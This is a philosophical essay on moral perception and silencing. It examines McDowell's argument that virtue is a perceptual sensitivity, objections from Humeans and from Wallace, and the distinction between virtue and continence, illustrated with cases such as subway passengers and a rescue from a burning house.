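# Moral perception, silencing and whether seeing what matters requires virtue

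## What it means to see what matters morally

Moral perception is the ability to become aware of what matters morally in a particular situation without inferring it from a general principle. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened, and that the fear calls for a slower explanation, usually doesn't consult a rule. Philosophers who follow Aristotle have long thought that good people are better at this. Some go further and claim that nobody can fully see what matters without being good, or at least without caring. John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that virtue is itself a sort of perceptual capacity, and Margaret Little argued in the 1990s that caring about people is part of what enables someone to see how they are faring. If they are right, moral knowledge differs from knowledge of chemistry, which a cruel person can acquire as fully as a kind one.

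### Two passengers and a standing woman

In 1991 the American philosopher Lawrence Blum published an example that later writers keep returning to, and Vance and Werner build their own account around it in *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022). John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. There are no free seats and some people are standing, though the car is not packed. One of those standing is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Blum concludes that Joan perceives something of moral value in the situation and John does not.

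John's eyesight and principles may both be sound. He may firmly believe that people should give up their seats to those who need them more, but the belief doesn't lead him to act because he never registers that someone nearby needs a seat. Blum generalised the point in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), arguing that skill in deliberation and high standards of impartiality may be of no use to a person who fails to perceive moral situations as moral. He thought moral philosophers had overlooked this because they concentrated on rules and choices, which become relevant only after someone has taken in the situation.

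Two more passengers help to distinguish John's failing from others. Suppose Paul sees that the woman is uncomfortable but doesn't judge this relevant to what anyone should do. Ruth also sees it, judges that she ought to offer her seat, and goes on reading. John fails to notice, Paul fails to judge relevance, and Ruth fails to act, but an observer would see no difference because all three stay in their seats.

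Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong, which a dog can do, from seeing its wrongness. In his example, we watch someone receive change for a hundred-dollar bill and then hear that person tell a friend who needs a small loan that there is no more cash. We have heard a lie, but it is a further question whether we have also perceived its wrongness.

Noticing comes in degrees, since John is not oblivious to the woman. He and Joan differ in what is salient to them, meaning which facts stand out from the others in the situation. Vance and Werner distinguish two forms of salience. A fact has functional salience when a person's perceptual or cognitive systems give it priority, so that it is more likely to guide thought and action. It has phenomenal salience when it figures in conscious experience as things do when one attends to them. McDowell uses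 the word in a more demanding sense, for the fact a person sees as the reason on which to act. A crying baby is salient to everyone in the car in the attentional sense, but perhaps only its father sees the crying as a reason to do anything. The distinction matters because few people would dispute the modest psychological claim that good people attend to different things from others, whereas the claim that they see different reasons is about what there is to know.

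Salience in the attentional sense matters morally in its own right. In *Virtue and Salience*, Chappell and Yetter-Chappell argue that ignoring a salient need reveals a greater lack of benevolent motivation than ignoring one that does not grab attention. They use this to help explain why failing to give to famine relief seems less bad than leaving a child to drown in front of you. By that standard, Ruth shows a greater lack of benevolent motivation than John. But the argument works only if a need can grab someone's attention without moving them to help, and it is much less clear that this is possible on McDowell's stricter sense of salience.

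### Virtue, self-control and concern

In everyday speech, a virtuous person is roughly someone who does the right thing. Aristotle meant something more demanding, a settled state of character in which a person sees, feels and acts rightly without inner struggle. If Joan is virtuous in this sense, she gets up at once without having to talk herself into it.

Ruth shows incontinence, or weakness of will, because her desire to stay comfortable leads her to act against her own view of what is right. Had she got up despite wanting to stay put, she would have shown continence, which is doing the right thing by overcoming a contrary desire. Aristotle ranks continence below virtue, though most people would call it good enough and some would admire it more than Joan's ease. McDowell builds on this ranking. He holds that in the virtuous person, the considerations on the other side are silenced rather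 than outweighed by the better reason. Denise Vigani, who defends the idea, describes silencing as certain considerations failing to operate as reasons in a virtuous person's practical reasoning.

The virtuous and the continent passenger both give up the seat, so we can't tell them apart by their conduct. Any difference must lie in what they see or feel.

Concern is a standing disposition to care about something, such as a friend's welfare, and it shows in attention, feeling and motivation. A person can have concern without being virtuous, as when a father is devoted to his own children but unfair to everyone else's. A passing wish, however, is not enough for concern. A man who gives up his seat to impress his date wants, for the moment, to help the woman with the bags, but he has no concern for her. The object of the concern also matters. A pickpocket in the same car would probably notice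 the woman's full hands before Joan did, but because he wants to steal from her rather than because he cares about her welfare.

People easily mistake motivational internalism for McDowell's view. It is the thesis that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. That motivation can be weak, so internalism is compatible with plenty of inner struggle, and Ruth is no counterexample if she felt even a slight pull to stand up. A counterexample would be a passenger who sincerely thought "I ought to get up" and felt no motivation to do so. Externalists, who reject the thesis, think such a person is possible. One can accept internalism while doubting that virtuous people perceive anything the rest of us miss.

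### Where the idea came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* presents Aristotle as the forefather of particularism, a family of views that distrust general principles and look to the particular case. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome will probably make people healthy, while someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, therefore requires recognising particulars. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls this recognition a kind of perception, and compares it to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle rather than to perceiving colours or sounds.

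Aristotle gives two accounts of how people come to see what matters morally, and the two are in tension. The first appeals to experience. He observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but nobody finds them practically wise, because particulars become familiar only with time. The second appeals to character. He says the "eye of the soul" does not reach its developed state without virtue, since wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. Pleasure and pain can also ruin a person's judgment about what to do, though not about the angles of a triangle.

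An observant old cynic might see what matters morally as well as anyone if experience were enough, but not if good character is also necessary. Aristotle concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good, though he left room for lesser achievements. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. Understanding, in his sense, is the ability to judge soundly about the same matters as practical wisdom, but only practical wisdom also involves commanding what to do. This at least hints that someone might grasp part of what the wise person grasps without being moved by it.

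The modern revival owes most to Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains that the moral philosophers she opposed thought everyone lives in the same world of facts, and that morality is a matter of what people then choose to do. She replied in a 1962 essay with a story about a mother-in-law, M, and her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, brusque and tiresomely juvenile, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M is very correct, and behaves beautifully to D throughout. Then D emigrates or dies, so nothing further can happen between them. M begins to suspect herself of snobbery and jealousy, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch thinks M has done something morally important, even though her conduct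 has not changed.

Murdoch calls what M does attention, a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, quotes Murdoch's description of it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". In Blum's story, a tap on the shoulder might give John what he lacks. Murdoch's story goes further, because M isn't missing any fact that someone could point out to her. Ratajczyk cites Christopher Cordner's observation that M registers no more details about D at the end than she did at the start. The same details have taken on a different character. If that counts as seeing better, a person can notice everything and still see badly, perhaps because of a moral fault such as jealousy.

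A sceptic will answer that M has only become nicer, swapping one set of slanted adjectives for another. Murdoch asks the reader to suppose that the new picture is truer, while granting that it need not have been. She seems right to grant this, because a flattering mistake about D could have felt exactly the same to M. The story therefore shows what an improvement in vision would be like, but gives no way to tell it from merely judging more kindly.

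M's case also shows that "seeing" cannot mean eyesight here, since D may be dead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* examines a related thesis, that sight, hearing and the other senses directly justify some moral beliefs, as when someone comes home to find a stranger hurting an elderly person for fun and believes at once that this is wrong. Critics object that wrongness has no characteristic look and cannot causally affect the eye. Neither objection applies to Murdoch's claim about M, because M can do all her looking in memory.

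The British philosopher David Wiggins contributed the term "salience". In work from the 1970s on Aristotle's theory of deliberation, he pointed out that it is seldom obvious which human concerns a situation involves. Often the hard part of practical thinking is picking out which features matter, before working out the means. McDowell adopted the term and connected it to virtue.

### Four questions, and how strong an answer to expect

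Few dispute that a good person needs to see well. Carr (2016), for example, argues that clear or correct perception is necessary for moral virtue, though it may not be sufficient. The converse, that seeing what matters requires virtue or concern, is disputed, and it is several claims rather than one. Four questions arise about someone who lacks the relevant concern, such as a person who does not care at all how strangers on trains are faring.

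1. Can they notice the fact, here that the woman is uncomfortable?
2. Can they identify it as morally relevant, and pick it out from the colour of her coat and the name of the next station?
3. Can they understand why it matters, well enough to explain it and to recognise the same point in an unfamiliar case?
4. Can they see it as the virtuous person does, with the reasons for staying seated silent?

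A defender of the link between seeing and caring can give a stronger or weaker answer to each question. The strongest answer is that full virtue is necessary, which a single continent person with the ability in question would refute. A more moderate answer is that some concern is necessary, though it may be patchy or often lose out to other desires. This is compatible with continent and incontinent people having the ability, but someone who had it and did not care at all would be a counterexample. The weakest answer is that concern merely helps: people who care notice more or make fewer mistakes, but others can get there too. No single case could refute this claim, so testing it requires comparing people who care more with people who care less.

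The question need not have the same answer in all four cases. The claim that noticing requires virtue looks hopeless, since bullies need to be fairly good at noticing. Hollinshead (2024), in *Vision and Virtue*, describes a bully who sees that an act will humiliate the victim and does it for that reason. Concern may still help people notice. Vance and Werner suggest that a virtuous person picks up subtler cues, such as an expression that lasts less than a second, and is less often wrong about whether someone is suffering. McDowell speaks of a reliable sensitivity, and being reliably right is much harder than being right once.

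The bold answer to the fourth question risks being true by definition. If "virtue" partly means that competing considerations are silenced, then this happens only in the virtuous. The open question is whether the silencing is part of what a person knows or only part of what a person feels.

This leaves relevance and understanding as the least settled topics. Hollinshead holds that a person can have moral knowledge without the right motives, but not moral understanding, because the right emotions are part of understanding. It is not obvious whether this is a discovery about understanding or a decision about how to use the word.

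The word "necessary" is also ambiguous about time. A nurse who cared about patients for twenty years and then burned out may still notice from the doorway that a patient is frightened. If so, concern is not necessary for exercising the skill, but it might have been necessary for acquiring it.

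## McDowell's argument that virtue is a form of perception

McDowell wants to make Socrates' claim that virtue is knowledge believable again. Much modern moral philosophy, as he describes it, starts with an account of which actions are right and then treats virtue as a disposition to perform them. McDowell instead tries to understand right conduct through the virtuous person's view of things. If virtue is a kind of knowledge, nobody could have all of that knowledge without being virtuous. The observant old cynic would therefore lack some of it, and experience alone couldn't supply what he lacks.

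### From kindness to knowledge

He takes kindness as his example because hardly anyone disputes that it is a virtue. The argument runs as follows.

1. We can rely on a kind person to behave kindly when the situation requires it.
2. This reliability doesn't come from blind habit. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time.
3. She therefore has a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires, and the awareness that a reliable sensitivity produces is knowledge.
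4. The requirement is her whole reason for acting. If she also needed an outside incentive, such as a good reputation, her action would not show kindness.
5. Her awareness of the requirement therefore completely explains each kind action, and the sensitivity behind that awareness explains all of them.
6. A virtue is, by definition, the state that accounts for the actions that manifest it.
7. So the sensitivity is the virtue.

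Steps 1 to 3 show only that kindness involves knowledge. On this view, a lioness defending her cubs is courageous only in a manner of speaking, because she acts from instinct and not from awareness that the situation calls for defending them. But a kind person need not think of her action as kind. It is enough that the action strikes her as the thing to do.

Step 4 is plausible. A man who visits his sick aunt so that the neighbours will think well of him is not showing kindness. But step 5 doesn't follow from it. Even if a person has no further reason for acting, something else may help explain why her reason moved her. McDowell admits the gap in a footnote. Two people can have the same reason to do something and only one of them do it, perhaps because the other is in some state, temporary or lasting, that stops reasons from having their usual effect. Exhaustion might be an example. Virtue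 would then consist of the sensitivity together with freedom from such obstructions, so someone could have the sensitivity and still lack virtue.

McDowell extends the argument from kindness to the other virtues, and thinks they all involve a single sensitivity. Suppose kindness is proper attentiveness to other people's feelings. A teacher marking exams knows that a low grade will upset one pupil, but she should act on the other pupils' right to fair marking. Someone who was merely gentle with people's feelings would raise the grade and act wrongly. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a truly kind teacher must also recognise rights and be able to tell when they take priority. That same sensitivity makes someone fair. Since any of the virtues may bear on the same situation, he concludes that nobody fully has one without having them all. For him, words like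 "kind" and "fair" describe different exercises of one ability to recognise what situations require.

This raises the standard considerably. A father who is devoted to his own children but unfair to everyone else's doesn't fully possess even kindness. One could reject the assumption and say that kindness sometimes leads people to act wrongly, but then kindness would no longer be a reliable sensitivity to what one should do, which would cast doubt on step 3. Keeping the assumption also creates a difficulty, because few people, if any, are virtuous in this sense. Claims about what the virtuous person sees therefore describe an ideal that actual people's perception only approximates.

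### The person who sees and stays put

The gap in the argument matters because of people like Ruth, the passenger who judges that she ought to offer her seat but goes on reading. If Ruth perceives the situation exactly as Joan does and still doesn't get up, that perception can't fully explain why Joan does. Joan must have something else as well, perhaps a desire to help. Her virtue would then consist of both the perception and this addition, so virtue would not be the same thing as knowledge.

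McDowell replies that the two perceptions do not match. Socrates would have attributed Ruth's failure to ignorance, which oddly implies that nobody ever knowingly fails to do the right thing. McDowell prefers an answer he finds in Aristotle, that Ruth does in a way perceive what Joan perceives, and her failure isn't an oversight, but her desire to stay comfortable clouds her appreciation of it. Ruth therefore has an inferior version of the view that moves Joan, rather than the same view without some extra ingredient.

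McDowell infers this clouding of perception from the claim that virtue is knowledge, not from studying people like Ruth. If virtue is knowledge, someone who fails to act virtuously cannot perceive the situation exactly as the virtuous person does. McDowell wants to keep the claim that virtue is knowledge, so he denies that the two perceptions can match. An opponent can accept the same conditional but argue that, because a match seems possible, virtue is more than knowledge. To choose between them, we need some reason to believe in the clouding that doesn't already assume that virtue is knowledge.

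In a footnote, McDowell closes the earlier gap by saying that a genuine exercise of the virtuous sensitivity would make action inevitable. A distracting desire would then prevent a person from having a clear view, rather than block the effect of one. This has to be true if virtue is knowledge, but he gives no evidence for it there. He says in the same note that he means only to suggest that weakness of will is no ground for dismissing the identification of virtue with knowledge out of hand. He also grants that a person can act against what she judges to be the better reason without her view being clouded. He doesn't regard this as a counterexample, because he thinks the virtuous person isn't weighing reasons, the contrary ones having been silenced. His denial that someone who fails to act virtuously can share the virtuous person's perception therefore rests largely on the idea of silencing,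 which needs its own defence.

Everyday experience gives the claim some support, since wanting something often does make people see less clearly. A man who would rather stay at home, for example, may tell himself that his friend probably wants to be alone. But Ruth need not be like him. Suppose we ask her about the standing woman, and she describes the discomfort as accurately as Joan does, explains equally well why it matters, and judges a dozen similar cases correctly. If the only sign of clouding is that she stays in her seat, then "clouded" just means that she doesn't act. The claim has content of its own only if clouding shows up somewhere else, perhaps in a facial expression she misses or a poorer explanation.

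Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, tries to explain what the difference in perception might be by comparing virtue with a radiologist's skill. An expert can correctly diagnose lesions from an X-ray in under 200 milliseconds, less time than it takes to move one's eyes deliberately, while a layperson may see little more than the outline of some ribs. The expert recognizes one region as the lungs and white traces in it as signs of disease because she has trained her eye with the help of anatomy and physics. Nagase thinks people learn virtue in a similar way. He argues that if the self-controlled person and the virtuous person see a situation differently, the self-controlled person has something to learn. If they saw it the same way and differed only in their desires, the self-controlled person could become virtuous only by dulling the appetites or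 strengthening the will.

The comparison makes it less strange to deny that two people's perceptions match, since people with equally good eyesight can see different things in the same object. Yet a lesion can be obvious to a radiologist who is indifferent to the patient. Nagase answers that classifying an action as noble already involves classifying it as something one cares about, but the opponent doubts exactly this. His list of routes to virtue also omits training that changes what a person enjoys. Someone who once forced herself to help can come to like helping, whether or not she sees anything new.

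Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, looks instead to how a person construes the facts in front of her. Wayne Wu, in *Attunement and Reason*, argues that many claims about moral perception are better understood as claims about attention. He explains the contrast between virtuous, continent and incontinent people by their attunement to reasons, meaning their readiness to attend to them. This is promising because one can in principle study where someone's attention goes without waiting to see what she does. Ruth's view might then be worse than Joan's in a way that doesn't depend on Ruth staying seated. But Joan may be readier to attend because she wants to help, in which case her desire would belong in the explanation after all.

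### Why no rulebook will do

Even if clouding is real, an objector may think that McDowell misuses the word "perception". To perceive something is to find out how the world is, regardless of what one wants, and what one wants is a fact about oneself. On the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, action always requires both a belief and a desire, which are distinct states. Perception could then give a person only part of her reason for acting. A Humean will say that what McDowell calls Joan's perception includes a desire.

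McDowell answers by considering whether everything the virtuous person knows about how to live could be written down as a set of universal principles. If so, we could explain each of her actions by what Aristotle's readers call a practical syllogism. The general premise might be that one should comfort friends in trouble and the particular premise that this friend is in trouble, from which it follows that she should comfort him. This would suit the objector, who could treat her acceptance of the general premise as a state of will, something like a standing desire, and limit what she perceives to the fact that her friend is in trouble.

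McDowell blocks this move with uncodifiability, the thesis that no set of rules, applied mechanically, captures what virtue requires. For example, the rule that one should comfort friends in trouble needs an exception for when one has promised to be elsewhere, then an exception to that exception for trivial promises, and then a further qualification for friends who keep getting into the same trouble. McDowell says that however subtle the code, a case will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong. Her view may never have been one that a formula could capture, so she needn't have changed her mind.

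He offers little direct argument for this. He cites Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and says that codification should look quite implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. He spends most of his effort attacking that prejudice, which rests on the assumption that someone who judges case after case without a formula can't be applying the same standard each time, and so must be making a series of fresh decisions. He argues against this assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

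A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and won't admit that he has made a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the ordinary understanding of "add 2" and his strange one. So does anything he might have said along the way, such as "I'm adding 2 each time." Evidence about what a person understands covers only a finite stretch of behaviour, so it can't reveal a mental mechanism that guarantees the rest.

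McDowell accepts that we can be confident the next pupil will write 1002, but he denies that this confidence rests on our having detected a mechanism inside her. Following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says it rests only on people's sharing interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, all of which Cavell called the "whirl of organism". He also describes a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 as expected but feels dissociated, as if habit had taken over from reason. The numbers are right, but writing them no longer strikes the pupil as going on in the same way.

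If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, the objector can't dismiss ethical judgement for depending on one. Two people may argue about whether a remark was cruel until one of them can only say, "You simply aren't seeing it." McDowell thinks there can still be a right answer. A skilful description of the remark, or a reminder of the point of having the concept, may persuade the other person, though neither is a proof. He adds that pupils learn to apply such concepts to new cases from a few examples and some surrounding talk, and that supposing they have guessed a hidden formula from so little only makes this harder to explain. He admits that ethics, unlike mathematics, has hard cases, and calls this a significant fact.

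The "add 2" example can remove one reason for thinking that ethics must be codifiable. But "add 2" is itself a rule that anyone can write down, so the example cannot show that ethics is uncodifiable. For the claim that ethics is uncodifiable, McDowell relies on his readers to agree that any code would go wrong somewhere.

### The friend and the party

Without rules, McDowell needs another way to explain how a general outlook on life leads to a particular action. He imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend. She is concerned for her friends' welfare and aware that this friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. McDowell calls this concern and awareness the core explanation, and says they are enough to make her motive completely intelligible. A Humean would explain her action in the same way.

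But the core explanation doesn't show that she acted virtuously. It would still be true if she had gone to her friend while believing that she ought to be somewhere else, say at the bedside of her dying father. She would have had the same concern and awareness, but acted against her own view of how to live. We still need to know why she acted on this concern and not another. A fixed ranking of concerns would explain that, but if virtue is uncodifiable, no ranking drawn up in advance will be right for every situation.

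McDowell therefore adds a stage before the core explanation. The woman has a conception of how to live, and she knows all the facts that might engage one of her concerns, such as her friend's trouble and the host's disappointment if she stays away. Her conception and this knowledge together produce a view of the situation in which one fact stands in the foreground, which is what McDowell means by perceiving a fact as salient. Once she sees her friend's trouble in this way, it engages her concern for her friends, and she goes to her friend.

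In a footnote, McDowell uses the two stages to show how a virtuous person can take account of a danger and then see it as no reason at all, so he doesn't have to say that courageous people ignore danger. Whether courage requires someone to face a risk depends partly on how grave the risk is compared with the importance of what she hopes to achieve. She takes this into account when she forms her view of the situation. If the risk isn't what then stands out to her, she sees it as no reason to run away.

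In this account, concern for friends plays a part only after one fact has become salient. The woman who neglects her dying father cares a great deal about her friend, and she goes wrong because of that concern. So on McDowell's view, caring about someone is not enough for seeing what a situation requires, which depends on a person's whole outlook. Noticing a fact requires much less. McDowell concedes, for the sake of argument, that merely being aware that a friend is in trouble moves nobody without a separate concern, so an uncaring person could have that awareness too.

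### Can the perception be taken apart?

The Humean can use this concession to argue that seeing the friend's trouble as salient is just the bare awareness that she is in trouble, combined with a desire. McDowell asks which desire it could be. It can't be concern for one's friends, because that belongs to the core explanation and doesn't account for why the friend's trouble stood out from the other facts. The woman's conception of how to live is a better candidate, and McDowell agrees that it is a motivating state. But because that conception is uncodifiable, nobody can say what it is without describing how she sees particular situations, so it can't be a separate component that combines with neutral awareness to produce her way of seeing them. Hunger is different, because anyone can understand what a hungry person wants, and why it makes sense for her to eat, without sharing a special view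 of food.

If virtue consisted in minimising suffering, we could state what the virtuous person wants without mentioning how she sees particular situations. Her perception would only need to supply facts about who is suffering and what would help, and a callous person could know the same facts. The argument against splitting would then fail, because it depends on uncodifiability. It can therefore be no more secure than McDowell's rather thin case for that thesis.

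Uncodifiability may not show that virtue is a form of perception, either. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, offers a Humean explanation, that our moral views resist codification because our moral desires are so many and so complex. The same is true of sexual desire. He says he could not produce rules that rank everyone by how desirable he finds them, and nobody takes this to show that attraction is something other than desire. We also don't need a special perception to explain why virtuous people behave consistently, because stable desires can produce consistent behavior. People predictably pursue drugs and put off work even when they think they should live differently.

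Sinhababu also defends the comparison with hunger. A hungry person's attention goes to the strawberries on a stall, and she gets impatient if the queue is slow. A kind person's attention goes to a pedestrian with a broken leg, and she gets impatient if her phone is slow to start up. The parallel is good but limited, because it concerns what kindness is like once someone is moved by it, whereas McDowell's argument is about why a person is moved by one concern and not another.

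McDowell could say that the procrastinator, despite having steady habits, is like the pupil who writes 1002 without any sense of going on in the same way. Virtue requires acting on the right concern, and a desire can be stable and strong without being the right one to act on. Sinhababu can accept this, because he thinks that morality is objective and that a person's desires can match the moral facts. He can say that virtuous people are simply those whose desires do match them. It is hard to see how uncodifiability alone could rule this out.

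He describes McDowell's perceptual capacity as one that does not include desire, which oversimplifies the dispute. Nagase quotes a later passage in which McDowell says that practical wisdom is a properly moulded state of a person's motivations and can at the same time be a state of the intellect. Both sides therefore agree that the virtuous person wants to help her friend, but they disagree about whether this desire is separate from her perception.

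McDowell's argument that the virtuous person's discernment and motivation are one is also weak because it shows only that we can't understand them separately. A person may still have one without the other. A comedian's sense of humour can't be codified, and nobody could understand what she is trying to do on stage without some appreciation of particular jokes. Yet she might stop wanting to make people laugh and still know which lines would work. In the same way, someone might keep a virtuous person's discernment and lose the motivation. McDowell would reply that such a person no longer sees the friend's trouble as salient, because he defines salience as seeing something as a reason that silences all others. But that definition can't settle how much of the friend's trouble the person still sees.

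McDowell also mentions a subtler opponent, who grants that the state cannot be split but denies that it is knowledge. This opponent argues that we have such perceptions only because people were able to bring us to care about certain things, so the perceptions don't reveal an independent reality. McDowell suspects that this view reflects an excessive faith in science, but says he cannot deal with it properly in his essay.

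### Wallace's defence of principles

R. Jay Wallace's *Virtue, Reason, and Principle* (1991) gives the most detailed reply to the essay's case against rules. Wallace describes a man driving home from work who stops to help push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. If the man had been taking a badly injured friend to hospital, we could have given the same core explanation of his stopping, but stopping would have been wrong. Wallace therefore agrees that we have to look to the driver's wider outlook, but he denies that this outlook must be uncodifiable. It might be a general desire to act in ways one can justify to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, which is T. M. Scanlon's account of moral motivation. Or it might be Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the test of whether one could will that everyone act on the same policy, which Kantians think has authority over people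 whatever they desire.

Wallace calls McDowell's description of principles as mechanically applied something of a caricature of theories based on principles. Kantians know that a principle telling people to be helpful is of little use without the judgement and imagination to work out what would be truly helpful in a given situation and culture. He also thinks McDowell gives no reason for a general scepticism about principles. Perhaps no formula could capture a whole good life, but morality may consist of limits on how people pursue their lives, and someone might well be able to state those limits. McDowell's phrase "conception of how to live" blurs the difference between a good life and these limits. Finally, Wallace rejects the suggestion that people look for principles because they want to justify morality from a standpoint outside it. He thinks Scanlon is trying to interpret moral practice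 and show what is appealing about it.

Wallace seems right about Scanlon's motives, and right that McDowell gives very little argument against principles as such. The best reply starts from Wallace's concession that it takes judgement to work out what would be truly helpful. If so, the driver's judgement, rather than a principle of helpfulness, explains why he stops on one evening and drives past on another. That judgement looks very like what McDowell calls the perception of salience.

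Wallace could respond that we use judgement only to find the action that satisfies the principle, while a separate desire to satisfy it motivates us. McDowell's defenders should reply that to know what someone could reasonably reject, one must already be able to tell a serious complaint from a petty one. That ability seems to be the very sensitivity that Scanlon's formula was supposed to spell out. This is a good answer on codification, but it doesn't show that anyone who can tell serious complaints from petty ones must care about them.

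Wallace is more sympathetic when he asks what judgement without principles could be like. It can't just be a flash of insight that the person is unable to explain. We expect the driver to be able to say why he should stop if he is on his way home to watch the news, but not if his friend needs a doctor. Wallace suggests the wine connoisseur as a better model, since she has no formula for good wine but can say what is good about a particular one. This fits McDowell's remarks about persuading people with a skilful description, and it means that a virtuous person should be able to explain what she sees.

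However, connoisseurs have authority only if they largely agree, and Wallace doubts that the virtuous do today. Thoughtful people differ, for example, over how much to give to charity. McDowell says that ethical reality is immensely difficult to see clearly and that selfish fantasy distorts our vision, so widespread disagreement shouldn't surprise him. But this leaves us no way to tell who is seeing clearly.

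*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* distinguishes being practically wise from having formed a particular ethical outlook, two things McDowell treats as one. The distinction may help. If the two are different, wise people might disagree because they have different outlooks, without any of them being blind to anything. It would then be hard to say in what sense they all have knowledge. Principles don't obviously handle such disagreements better, since Kantians and utilitarians disagree about which principles are correct. Wallace says only that the search for principles, if completed, would give us a framework for resolving disputes.

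Wallace also worries that the connoisseur model makes virtue esoteric. If only the initiated can appreciate virtue's reasons, as only an experienced drinker can taste what distinguishes a particular claret, it is unclear what claim virtue has on anyone else. McDowell accepts part of this. On Wallace's reading of his other essays, McDowell thinks that someone indifferent to morality need not be irrational and needs conversion more than argument. In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) responds on McDowell's behalf to a related complaint, that moral reasons as McDowell conceives them are incomplete without a fully Kantian theory.

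Wallace prefers to keep general principles as a framework that anyone can grasp, with connoisseurship needed only to apply them. A person without refined judgement could then understand why morality makes demands on her, but still choose wrongly between a friend and a party.

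## Silencing: what happens to the reasons against acting well

McDowell needs silencing to deny that Ruth sees what Joan sees. If Joan's reason to stay seated were merely outweighed by her reason to stand, Ruth could agree with her about every reason and its strength and still not get up.

### One brave act, described twice

Elena comes home to find the house next door on fire. Her neighbour, who cannot walk unaided, is calling from an upstairs bedroom. The fire engine is ten minutes away and the smoke is thickening, but the stairs are still sound. Elena might die if she goes in, and her neighbour will almost certainly die if she doesn't. She goes in, and we can assume that courage requires it.

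Most philosophers would say that her neighbour's danger gave Elena a reason to go in and her own danger gave her a reason to stay out. On this view, called the outweighing model, she was right to go in because the first reason was stronger, but the second still counted against going in.

McDowell holds that the prospect of burning to death, normally an excellent reason to keep out of a burning house, gives Elena no reason to stay out when courage requires her to go in. Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, quotes a 1978 essay in which McDowell says that nobody who properly appreciates the demands of virtue weighs them against other reasons, "not even on a scale which always tips on their side".

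The claim covers only situations in which virtue clearly requires something. Bakhurst suggests that an accused person's innocence silences any reason of expediency for convicting them, but that an ordinary practical reason can sometimes defeat the moral case against a trivial lie. He doubts that anyone can say without circularity how important a moral reason must be to silence the others, and he is not sure that this matters. It does matter for testing the view, because whenever a contrary consideration still seems to count, a defender can answer that the requirement must not have been clear or important enough. That answer is hard to give in Elena's case, where the requirement is about as clear as requirements get.

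### Would weighing abolish virtue?

If Elena's brother Marco had come home first, he too would have gone in, but only by fighting an urge to run. In Aristotle's terms, Marco is continent and Elena is virtuous. McDowell's main argument is that the outweighing model can't explain this difference.

If Elena gives the danger some weight as a reason to run, he asks, why shouldn't we suppose that she feels an inclination to run that is as strong as the reason? As long as her inclinations stay in proportion to her reasons, she will always act on the better reason, and it is hard to see what more virtue could demand. But then she is doing what Marco does, perhaps with less effort. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that a truly courageous person does care about surviving, so it would be a mistake to distinguish Elena from Marco by saying that she doesn't. Geoffrey Scarre makes the same point in *The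 continence of virtue*: a man so tired of life that he didn't mind losing it would deserve no particular credit for risking it.

Silencing provides the difference in kind that McDowell wants. Elena values her life but sees no reason to run, so she has no urge to overcome. On McDowell's view, Marco's urge to run shows that a contrary desire has clouded his appreciation of what he sees.

The argument depends on the step from weighing a reason to feeling an inclination. This step assumes what Haug calls judgment internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she has a reason to do something must have some motivation to do it. This view extends motivational internalism from moral judgments to judgments about reasons of every kind, and it is doubtful. Schuster (2020), in *Complex Harmony*, points out that someone who cares about her health can order dessert without feeling drawn to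 another helping of raw kale, even though her health is still a reason to eat the kale. If people can recognise a reason and feel no urge to act on it, Elena can count the danger as a reason to run without being tempted to. On the outweighing model, the difference between her and Marco can then simply be that he is tempted and she isn't.

McDowell describes a temperate person who recognises that a fifth doughnut would be pleasant but doesn't want it. Haug thinks this conflicts with judgment internalism. McDowell could reply that for the temperate person the pleasure is no reason to eat the doughnut, so she isn't judging that she has a reason. But if she can recognise the pleasure without wanting the doughnut, it's unclear why she couldn't also recognise that the pleasure is a weak reason and still not want the doughnut.

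Vigani sets out a second argument from McDowell, about people who give in to temptation. A man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. The woman behind him judges that she ought to return it, but pockets it. If she reached her judgment by weighing the pleasure of spending the money against the man's claim to it, she should already have taken the pull of that pleasure into account, so it is hard to see how it can still move her. Anything strong enough to move her ought to make her reconsider her judgment, yet she never doubts it.

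This argument overlooks that a reason can keep its motivating force after it has been outweighed. A smoker who has considered the pleasure of a cigarette, and decided for good reasons against it, may want it as badly as before. The argument is also hard to square with McDowell's concession in *Virtue and Reason* that people can weigh reasons, decide which is better and act on the worse one without any clouding of their judgment. If that is possible, weighing doesn't remove the losing reason's force. Neither argument, then, shows that contrary reasons must be silenced for virtue to differ from continence.

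### Counting the danger once

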